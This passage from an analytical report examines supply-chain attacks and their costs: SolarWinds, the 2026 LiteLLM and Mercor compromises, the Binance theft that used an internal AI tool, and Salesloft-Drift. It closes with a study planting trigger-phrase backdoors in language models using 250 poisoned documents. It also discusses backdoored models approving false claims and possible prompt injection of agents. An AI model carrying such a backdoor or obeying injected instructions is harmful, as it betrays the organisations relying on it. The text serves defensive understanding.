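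Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a poisoned version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, where the malicious code could not contact its controllers. The attackers pursued only a few of the rest. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure and based it partly on a sample of internet traffic. But CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and three other agencies also found that the attackers had gone further at only a small share of the 18,000, including fewer than ten federal agencies. Their *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) describes the operation as intelligence gathering.

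The victims were few but valuable. Fortune (2023) reported that they included the federal prosecutors' office in New York, the acting secretary of homeland security and members of the department's cybersecurity staff, some of whom hunted for foreign threats. The American government formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). It imposed sanctions on Russian technology companies and expelled ten diplomatic personnel, partly in response to other Russian actions.

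Several national security experts considered the SolarWinds hack traditional spying, some of which governments normally tolerate, according to Insurance Journal's *Russian Spy Agency SVR Responsible for SolarWinds Hack* (2021). The US Treasury replied that the hack's scope and scale set it apart. The White House argued that the SVR could have disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, and that private companies had to pay for the clean-up. Although the SVR showed restraint, customers had to investigate their networks whether or not the attackers had used their access.

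### What SolarWinds lost

SolarWinds' share price fell about 25% in two days and about 35% by the end of December, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's announcement of charges against the company (SEC, 2023). Customers reacted less than investors. More than 90% had been renewing their maintenance contracts, and the company expected a rate in the low to mid 80s for 2021, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The rate was 87% in the first quarter, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*, and 88% for the whole year, according to the company's earnings call, transcribed by Fintool.

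On that call SolarWinds cited its customers' trust. Renewals don't prove trust, because replacing a program that monitors a whole network takes time and money, and a customer might renew while adding checks or planning to leave. The day after the disclosure, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down affected copies of Orion, and the American government stopped using it for a while. But the finance chief later said that federal customers were renewing too, with a little more effort from the company.

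SolarWinds spent $3.5 million on the breach in late 2020 and expected another $20 million to $25 million in related expenses, which were modest direct costs for a company with revenue of more than $1 billion. SolarWinds (2025) reported revenue of $796.9 million for 2024, but the company had separated from its N-able business in the meantime, so the decline doesn't measure lost trust. Unlike DigiNotar, which was bankrupt within a month, SolarWinds stayed in business, and the investment firm Turn/River Capital bought it in April 2025 in a deal that SolarWinds (2025) valued at $4.4 billion.

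In October 2023 the SEC charged SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, with fraud, alleging that they had misled investors by overstating the company's security and hiding known weaknesses. In a 2018 internal presentation, an engineer had called the remote-access arrangements "not very secure". In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, leaving only the claims about a security statement on the company's website (Prager and Sarlitto, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again, so no court decided whether the statement had misled investors. The SEC said that its decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025).

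### Why espionage is harder to price

NotPetya's victims knew within minutes that something was wrong, and their accountants could add up lost sales, new computers and overtime. The losses from SolarWinds are harder to measure because a spy tries to leave everything working. The published figures cover the clean-up and the fall in share price, but not what Russia learned from the prosecutors' e-mail or how it used the information. SolarWinds could repair Orion, but the SVR would still have the information it had already read.

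Estimating such a gain requires evidence from the spy's side. Crosignani and colleagues cite Glitz and Meyersson (2020), who studied the economic returns to East Germany's state-sponsored industrial espionage. East Germany's secret-police files became available after the state collapsed, but no comparable archive exists for the SVR.

Visible losses are therefore a poor guide to what a rival gained. NotPetya caused enormous damage, some of it in Russia, while the Orion compromise cost SolarWinds far less and may have been more useful to Moscow. As in the DigiNotar case, the attackers gained before any trust was lost, because the spying depended on customers continuing to rely on Orion.

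Attackers can use the same access for spying or for destruction. The attackers who compromised M.E.Doc could collect information for weeks before they destroyed anything, and the White House feared that the SVR could have moved from spying to disruption. A company that discovers a backdoor cannot know which use the attacker intended.

### Poisoned updates to AI systems

The ordinary software in an AI system is exposed to the same kind of attack. If the insurer's chatbot automatically installs new versions of vLLM or LangChain, an attacker who alters one of those updates can reach the insurer just as the attackers who compromised M.E.Doc reached Merck. Attacks on AI developers' tools in 2026 worked this way.

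The effect of a poisoned model update depends on how customers get the model. A SolarWinds Orion customer could avoid the poisoned update by delaying installation. An insurer that rents a model may not have that choice, but the provider can restore the old version for everyone at once. A poisoned release of an open-weight model would spread more slowly but could remain in use for years.

Unlike NotPetya, model weights also do not copy themselves from computer to computer. A backdoored model would need tools and credentials to spread, which an AI agent may have. Cutting off internet access protected some Orion customers because the malicious code needed instructions from its controllers. It would protect the insurer less well against a backdoored model, because the trigger could arrive inside an ordinary claim form and the model could then approve a false claim without contacting anyone outside.

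SolarWinds' main fix would work for only part of an AI system. The company now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection. AI developers can do this for the programs around a model but not for its weights, because two training runs that no one has tampered with still produce different weights.

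The downstream losses from NotPetya also suggest keeping an alternative supplier. Customers with few other suppliers lost the most, and a business that depends on one rented AI model could be in a similar position. A second model would help if the first provider failed, as long as the two did not run on the same poisoned software. Maersk could also fall back on employees who still knew how to do the work by hand, but a company that has handed that work to AI may no longer have enough of them.

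## LiteLLM, Mercor and Miasma, 2026: stolen credentials spread through AI developers' tools

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to whichever of more than 100 language models it chooses. Companies can use it to keep a second model in reserve. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published altered versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. The victims included Mercor, which makes training data for several leading AI developers. A worm called Miasma spread through other developer tools in May and June. In October an attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish another harmful version. Both Miasma's packages and the October release passed checks meant to show where software came from.

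### Why a scanner and a gateway are valuable targets

TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner from the firm Aqua Security. Developers use Trivy to check their software for known flaws, usually in a build pipeline, the automatic process that tests, packages and publishes a program. A scanner has to read the files it checks, and the pipeline often holds the credentials for publishing the program. An altered scanner can copy those credentials from every project that runs it.

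A gateway holds a different set of credentials. It needs a separate key for each provider it sends requests to, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it therefore stores the most valuable keys in a company's AI system. A thief can use them to run models at the company's expense. If the insurer from the earlier example sent its chatbot's traffic through a gateway, an attacker who controlled it could also read the questions staff asked about claims.

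The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that LiteLLM was downloaded 97 million times a month and estimated that 36% of cloud environments contained it. Some of those users did not choose to install it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that other programs, such as frameworks for building AI agents, could install it automatically as a dependency.

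### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from 19 March, when attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on for GitHub, the site where many developers store and build their code. Projects that used one of those labels to fetch an older version received malicious code instead.

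The code searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials and sent them to a site whose address resembled Aqua Security's. If the transfer failed, it could use the victim's GitHub account to create a public repository (an online folder for code) and leave the stolen data there for the attackers to collect.

Over the next three days, the attackers used stolen credentials to alter dozens of packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. They automated the work with a worm, a program that spreads itself. The worm took a developer's token, found the packages that the token could update, and published an altered version of each. It copied the original descriptions so the packages looked normal. On 23 March the attackers altered tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

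The attackers reached LiteLLM the next day. According to *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, the project's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it picked up the harmful one. Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* identifies the important credential as a token for PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. With it, the attackers could upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without changing the project's public source code.

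The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.7 ran the malicious code when a program used LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. They also installed a backdoor that could download more programs later. Uninstalling LiteLLM was therefore not enough, and Datadog Security Labs advised victims to replace every credential that the affected machine could reach.

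Published accounts disagree about when attackers compromised LiteLLM. The Next Web and the lawsuit it describes against Mercor both give 27 March. But LiteLLM's report dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned a security mailing list about it on 25 March. The later date may come from the campaign's next attack, on 27 March, when the attackers altered a telephone-software package called Telnyx.

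The accounts also differ on how long the altered versions were online. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* says about five and a half hours. The longer figure counts the time until the packages were completely deleted, which had happened by 16:00 UTC. PyPI had quarantined them after about 40 minutes, so that is the better estimate of how long people could install them normally. LiteLLM still sensibly told customers to check anything they had installed up to 16:00.

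### How many organisations were exposed, and how many were harmed

People and automated systems download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes. This figure is not an estimate of the number of victims, because many of those requests would have been for older versions and a single company's pipelines can download the same package thousands of times. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

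The most widely repeated figures come from the security company CloudSEK, which counted more than 2,500 companies in a "reconstructed exposure dataset" and 434,000 "potentially exposed" build pipelines. These figures describe who could have lost credentials, but some reports presented them as a count of thefts. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, for example, wrote that according to CloudSEK the attack had harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK sells a service that monitors AI systems for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number.

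iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports that Australian police gave a lower figure for the whole campaign, saying TeamPCP had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. They estimated that the campaign had enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, and that repairs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The credential count comes closer to measuring harm, but a stolen credential does no further damage if its owner replaces it before anyone uses it.

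Far fewer organisations are known to have suffered more than exposure. The attackers renamed 44 of Aqua Security's internal repositories to advertise their success. The Next Web reported that the European Union's computer emergency team had attributed a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign. Mercor, which had the most to lose commercially, described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, but few of the others have reported comparable losses.

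### What the attack cost Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and grade examples for AI developers. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October 2025, when the company was two years old, investors valued it at $10 billion.

The stolen data amounts to about four terabytes, according to court filings and the hackers' claims. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Lapsus$, a separate extortion group, claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data. Security researchers think it was working with TeamPCP.

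These claims are hard to reconcile with the police figures, because four terabytes is more than ten times the 300 gigabytes that police gave as a minimum for the entire campaign. Police may have counted only the data they had traced, or only what TeamPCP's own malware took. The hackers also had a reason to exaggerate, because they were trying to sell the data.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. On 1 April a resident of Hawaii filed a class action in a federal court in California, accusing Mercor of inadequate security and of not sufficiently monitoring the open-source software it relied on. No ruling or settlement has been reported.

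By July Mercor was negotiating with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that the company had at least one offer at that price, although the talks were at an early stage and might fail. According to the article's headline, Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but it still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

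Mercor's experience supports part of the four-step argument. The attack succeeded, and Meta, a large customer, stopped relying on Mercor. However, Meta did not stop training AI models, and Mercor's other big customers and prospective investors do not seem to have left. A high valuation does not prove that investors trusted Mercor's security. They may have expected demand for expert training data to grow so quickly that the breach would not matter much.

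### What a rival could learn from training data

An AI developer that wants its model to give better answers about insurance law might pay lawyers to write difficult questions, good answers and a guide for scoring the model's attempts. A competitor that obtained the guide would learn what the developer rewards. With a large set of such orders, it would also learn which skills the developer was working on, how much data the developer thought each one needed and which kinds of example it had stopped buying.

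The Next Web argues that this knowledge is worth more than the data itself, because a competitor could assemble a similar dataset more easily than it could work out the training method. Knowing the method could save a competitor many failed experiments, but the competitor would still need its own specialists, chips and a capable model to train. The information would also lose value as the developer changed its methods. No one has reported that the stolen files included model weights, which a competitor would need to run the models of Mercor's customers.

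It is also uncertain whether the thieves obtained any lab's methods. The list of stolen data covers Mercor's software, user records, interviews and identity documents. It does not include instructions from the labs, but these could be in the software or the database, so the labs had good reason to check. A foreign intelligence service might find the user records more useful than the instructions, because the records could identify thousands of people who help train American models.

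There is no public evidence that a rival company or state bought the data or used it to improve a model. As with the prosecutors' e-mail in the SolarWinds case, such evidence would probably have to come from the buyer. Any gain might also stay inside the United States, because Mercor's four best-known customers are competing American companies, and one could learn another's methods without China gaining anything.

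The attackers appear to have wanted money. One of their programs deleted files on computers that seemed to be in Iran and installed a backdoor on others, but this does not show that a government directed them. In August Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with 14 offences between them. In *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, Martin (2026) reports that police accuse both of being "principal participants" whom the group paid in cryptocurrency. A state could still benefit by buying what such a group steals.

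### Miasma and the spread of worms

TeamPCP altered a tool that programmers use, stole credentials from those programmers and used the credentials to alter more tools. If each altered tool gave the attackers access to two new ones, they would reach 1,024 tools in the tenth round (2¹⁰). Real campaigns slow down as victims replace their credentials and the attackers run into the same developers again, but the victims have to act faster than an automated program.

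In May such attacks became easier for others to carry out, when someone published the source code for the third version of TeamPCP's worm, Shai-Hulud. The group then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack. According to Krebs, the group scored entries by how many downloads the altered packages had, which encouraged contestants to attack the most popular software. The security firm Dataminr concluded that TeamPCP was using the contest to find recruits and planned to buy any valuable access the contestants obtained. Once the code was public, a similar worm was no longer good evidence that TeamPCP was behind an attack.

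AI developers were among the targets that month. On 11 May researchers at Aikido Security discovered altered versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages. One was the official package for connecting to the models of Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral attack explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects directly to Mistral's service and doesn't install that package. TeamPCP also claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories after a GitHub developer installed an altered extension.

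The Miasma worm spread in May and June and led to the disabling of Microsoft repositories. Disabling a repository stops it from distributing harmful code but also prevents programs that depend on it from fetching legitimate code, so tampering can make software unavailable as well as harmful.

Miasma also targeted AI coding tools, which usually run with their user's permissions. These tools can read a project's files and run commands, and they may hold tokens for the AI service and the code repository. Malware that takes over a tool or steals its tokens can do much of what the programmer can do. The programmer may not notice the malware's commands among the dozens that the tool normally runs.

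Some of the harmful packages that Miasma produced carried valid provenance records, which are signed statements of where a file came from and how it was made. If a worm gets into a project's legitimate build process, that process will make the harmful package and correctly record how it was made, so no forgery is needed.

### How a true record can accompany a harmful package

In March, in one of LiteLLM's two compromises, the attackers bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded their files to PyPI with a stolen token. LiteLLM then separated the stages of its pipeline and began signing its Docker images so that customers could confirm that a release came from the project. If LiteLLM had already been signing its PyPI releases, and customers had required a valid signature, they could have rejected the March versions.

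In October the attacker took over the pipeline itself. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for AI coding agents. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file from view, but never cancelled the key.

The agents needed permission to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. For this, the system used a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, rather than a limited account. The token gave access to every repository. On 10 October, 136 days after the key became public, an attacker used the key to enter the system and take the token. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI services.

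LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in its office had to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to publish corrections faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code, and used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and another's to approve it. LiteLLM acknowledged in a later review that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

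A customer who checked the release could have reached several wrong conclusions from accurate information:

| What the records could truthfully state | What a customer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's release system built this file | LiteLLM's staff decided to build it |
| Two engineers' accounts started and approved the release | Two engineers started and approved it |
| Nobody has changed the file since LiteLLM signed it | The file is safe |

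If the record had named the repository the code came from, a customer who knew which repository to expect could have spotted the substitution. But the attacker had the owner's token and could have put the malicious code in the usual repository instead. The record would then have looked normal, much as SolarWinds' signature did.

The second attack also lasted longer. Jensen and Wang report that the harmful version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images that had protected customers in March were infected this time. LiteLLM removed them only at 14:20 because it first had to wake the people with access. Cornelißen reports that even the label "main-stable" pointed to an infected image. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

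LiteLLM replaced its signing key after the attack. In November it began using "keyless" signing, in which the build process receives a temporary key for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. An attacker who controlled the build process could still obtain a valid signature, so preventing a repeat of October depends more on who can change and approve a release. Jensen and Wang think the approval rule requiring the office device might not have stopped the attacker, who could have used the owner's token to remove the rule.

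Customers could have avoided all three harmful versions of LiteLLM by waiting a day before installing any new version. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the software that LiteLLM uses. But waiting is risky when a new version fixes a serious flaw, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack anyone who has not installed it. LiteLLM thinks AI agents have made this easier, and it now gives organisations the most urgent fixes privately before publishing them. Those organisations can protect their systems before the flaw becomes public, but they have to install the new version before outside researchers can examine it.

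## The Binance theft of October 2026: an internal AI tool used by thieves

On 29 October 2026, a week after the second attack on LiteLLM, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. During the attack, they used one of the company's own AI tools to get from one employee's computer to two others. The theft may be the largest in financial history, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

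Most of what is known about the AI tool comes from the incident report that Binance published on 3 November. Binance was investigating itself, and the thieves' malware had deleted some of the logs. The company plans to invite outside experts to review its findings but has not set a date.

### From a job interview to the wallets

Customers leave cryptocurrency with an exchange much as they leave money with a bank. The exchange keeps some of it in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so it can pay withdrawals quickly. Moving coins out of a wallet requires a digital signature made with the wallet's private key.

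Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* gives the fullest summary of the report, which calls the first two victims Engineer A and Engineer B. In June, Engineer A, who worked on the wallet systems, searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew Engineer A's job and who else worked on the wallets.

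In September someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job site. Engineer B had two interviews, the second with the supposed chief executive of a fake company. The interviewers then asked Engineer B to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment installed malware, which Binance's security software missed.

On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more computers, those of Engineer A and a third engineer who also worked on the wallets. Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. With that token, the attackers could start their own program inside Binance's systems. *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs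 found the attackers had been rehearsing for at least 36 hours before the theft.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the theft, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. The thieves didn't need one, because their program sent requests to the internal service that signs transactions, bypassing the usual withdrawal approvals. DigiNotar's intruder had obtained false certificates in much the same way, by using the company's servers to sign them.

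### Nearly four hours

The times below come from Binance's report and from the public record of transactions, which Onchain Diary examined the day after the theft.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The thieves sign in to the third engineer's computer and start their program |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send out 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency |
| 20:20 | The thieves' code gains control of a large Ethereum wallet |
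| 20:24 | One transaction takes about 167,000 ether, $1.6 billion in Tether's dollar coin and dozens of other tokens from that wallet |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer takes another 2,962 ether |
| 00:10 | Binance cancels the thieves' control of the wallet |

Ethereum is the blockchain that carries ether and many other tokens. In 2025 its maintainers added a feature that lets a wallet's owner authorise a program to act for the wallet. The thieves got Binance's signing service to authorise a program of their own. Binance had divided control of the key among several parties, who had to cooperate to produce a signature. This protects against the theft of a single key, but it also meant that no single key could cancel the authorisation, and staff had to devise a procedure for cancelling it during the attack. A faster procedure would have stopped the later transfers, but it could hardly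 have saved the $1.6 billion in Tether's coin, about a quarter of the total stolen, that left within twenty minutes of the first theft.

### What the AI tool contributed

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the theft was the victim's AI tool, whether or not the attacker also had AI, and that the other steps needed no AI.

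The report supports most of Segal's claim. Binance had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake job interviews and malware disguised as developers' tools, so its staff knew these methods well. Using an AI product as bait was not new either. In April a rival exchange, Bybit (2026), had warned of malware aimed at people searching for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although nothing published links that campaign to Binance. The main exception is the Ethereum feature, which was also fairly new and affected how long the theft lasted more than the AI tool did.

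It is harder to judge how much the AI tool mattered, because Binance has not explained how the attackers used it. The tool may have been able to run commands on other engineers' computers, or may have stored credentials for them. If so, an ordinary maintenance program with the same permissions would have been just as useful to the thieves. NotPetya spread through Merck using stolen administrator passwords, without AI. The attackers might instead have used prompt injection, or asked the tool in plain English which engineers could deploy programs to the wallet servers, which might have saved days of searching. Both methods would have depended on the tool being a language model, but Binance has published no evidence of either.

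Some coverage gave the tool a larger role than the report does. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) begins by describing hackers who used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. But her timeline places its use nine days before the theft, when the attackers were moving between employees' computers. They later emptied the wallets with stolen credentials and a script. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) correctly points out that the report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

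The published account of the Binance theft does not show that the attackers used AI of their own. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a newspaper column written before the incident report, thought it likely that the attackers had used AI hacking tools, since they had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. The break-in is weak evidence of this, because a patient group with a convincing fake recruiter could have done the same without AI. AI can help with such work, though. Lee cites a case that Google disclosed in September, in which an attacker used AI to plan, build and run a large theft of credentials in under six hours.

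### The Salesloft-Drift breach of August 2025

The theft of more than 700 companies' data through Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, shows more clearly what a thief can gain from an AI product's permissions. Drift talked to visitors on a company's website and recorded promising ones in the company's Salesforce account. It needed an access token for each company's account, and Salesloft held all the tokens.

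Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. In August, they spent about ten days copying customers' records, then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys, which customers sometimes paste into messages when asking for technical help. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

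A scheduling program or a mailing-list service with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The conditions attached to a token mattered more than the kind of product that held it. Okta, which sells login systems, was also a Drift customer, and the thieves tried its token too. They failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved network addresses.

The Salesloft and Binance cases differ in who was harmed and what they lost. Salesloft was an outside supplier, so hundreds of companies lost data through a single break-in. Binance's AI tool was internal and the damage stayed within the company, but its computers could move billions of dollars. Salesloft took Drift offline in September 2025, whereas Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

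### Why connected AI tools concentrate access

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has forty computer systems and a typical employee can use five of them. A thief who steals that employee's password can reach five systems. The insurer then introduces an AI assistant for all its staff and gives it a single account. The account needs access to all forty systems for the assistant to be useful to everyone, so anyone who takes control of the account can reach all forty.

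The insurer could instead have the assistant act with the permissions of whichever employee is asking. A thief with one stolen password would then still reach only five systems, though perhaps search them faster. Binance has not disclosed which arrangement it used, or whether Engineer B could have controlled the other two computers without the AI tool. If the engineer could, the tool only saved the attackers some effort. If not, Binance had given the tool powers that the engineer lacked, and the attackers gained them by taking over the engineer's machine.

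Any shared program can concentrate access in this way, but it is more likely with an AI assistant, because each new connection makes the assistant more useful to staff. Each connection also increases what a thief could reach through it. A program that copies invoices from e-mail into the accounts does one fixed job, so an administrator can work out which permissions it needs. An assistant is supposed to handle whatever staff think of next, so the administrator has to guess. There is a reason to grant too much, since refusing a request annoys a colleague immediately, while an unnecessary permission may do no harm for years.

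Misuse of an AI assistant is also harder to notice. If the invoice program starts reading personnel files, something is wrong, but an assistant might have good reasons to read both personnel files and contracts on the same day. Lee argues that a company needs to check whether an AI agent is doing permitted work, as well as whether the right account has logged in. The attackers at Binance and Salesloft both used credentials that the companies' systems accepted as genuine. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from such an attack, but would usually make the tools less convenient.

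### Where the money went

The thieves took about $6.34 billion, by Binance's preliminary estimate. They took 18,270 bitcoin, worth roughly $1.4 billion at that evening's price, along with XRP, ether and Tether's dollar coins.

About 40% of the stolen assets were stablecoins, digital coins that the issuing company promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer can block coins at a particular address, so a thief may hold coins but be unable to spend them. Huamani (2026) reported in *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle, another issuer, more than $800 million. By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, and the FBI observed the thieves converting what they held mainly into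 ether.

Binance also announced that it had "replenished" 98% of the affected assets. EconoTimes repeats the incident report's date for this figure, 31 October, but Onchain Diary notes that Binance's own update that day gave about 90%, and that its updates did not reach 98% until 4 November. The figure is the share of the missing coins that Binance had replaced at its own expense, so it should not be added to the 45%. Binance cannot recover the frozen coins until the issuers and the authorities decide what to do with them. If it recovers all of them, the theft will have cost it about $3.5 billion, and if it recovers none, $6.3 billion. Both amounts exclude the cost of investigation and repairs.

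### Customers, prices and regulators

Bitcoin fell 3.2% on the evening of the theft, to just under $79,000. Binance temporarily suspended deposits and withdrawals. Over nine and a half hours on 1 November, customers withdrew $4.65 billion and deposited $1.01 billion. The net outflow of $3.64 billion was about 2% of the $171 billion the exchange held.

That was a large outflow for one morning and afternoon, but it did not threaten the exchange. Binance's promise to cover every loss probably helped, because customers who expect to be repaid have less reason to hurry. Some withdrawals were still unavailable, however. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) described a phased reopening in which holders of litecoin and five other tokens had to wait until at least mid-November. *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (EconoTimes,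 2026) reported that by 26 November Binance had restored withdrawals, apart from interruptions on a few networks. We cannot tell from one day's outflow how many customers left for good, or whether those who stayed trusted Binance or only its ability to pay. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, was already confident on 2 November that the exchange would recover.

24/7 Wall St. predicted that regulators would cite Zhao's remark about AI to argue for stricter oversight of exchanges. The official response in the first days was mostly police work. Law enforcement helped coordinate Circle's freeze, and the FBI named a culprit.

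### What North Korea gained

The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean state hacking operation. TRM Labs reached the same conclusion and blames the group for the previous record cryptocurrency theft, which was less than a quarter as large. North Korea denies the FBI's accusation.

If the attribution is right, the theft left the North Korean government with up to $3.5 billion that nobody had frozen. It will probably have less to spend, because brokers who turn stolen coins into cash take a share and investigators may freeze more of the coins. Even so, the sum is very large for North Korea. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, together worth about $3 billion, and that the proceeds reportedly helped pay for nuclear and other weapons. International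 sanctions shut North Korea out of most ordinary banking and trade, so money it can move without a bank is especially useful.

As in the DigiNotar and SolarWinds cases, the attackers gained before anyone lost trust. North Korea gained as soon as the coins moved, and would have gained just as much if no one had lost trust in AI tools. It could spend the money on weapons without winning any customers for North Korean technology.

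## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

The AI tool that thieves used at Binance may have worked as its makers intended. An attacker can also change the model inside such a tool, by planting text in its training data or by altering its files before a customer downloads them. Researchers have shown that both methods can give an AI agent a backdoor, but they have had much less success detecting one.

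### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure data poisoning by the share of the training text that an attacker controlled, and earlier experiments assumed about 0.1%. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 0.1%, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning should have become harder as models grew.

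Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, received about 10 or 40 tokens per weight. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

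The team tried to plant a harmless behaviour: writing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

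The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's training text, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The smallest model's share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as large, but the effect was similar. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text.

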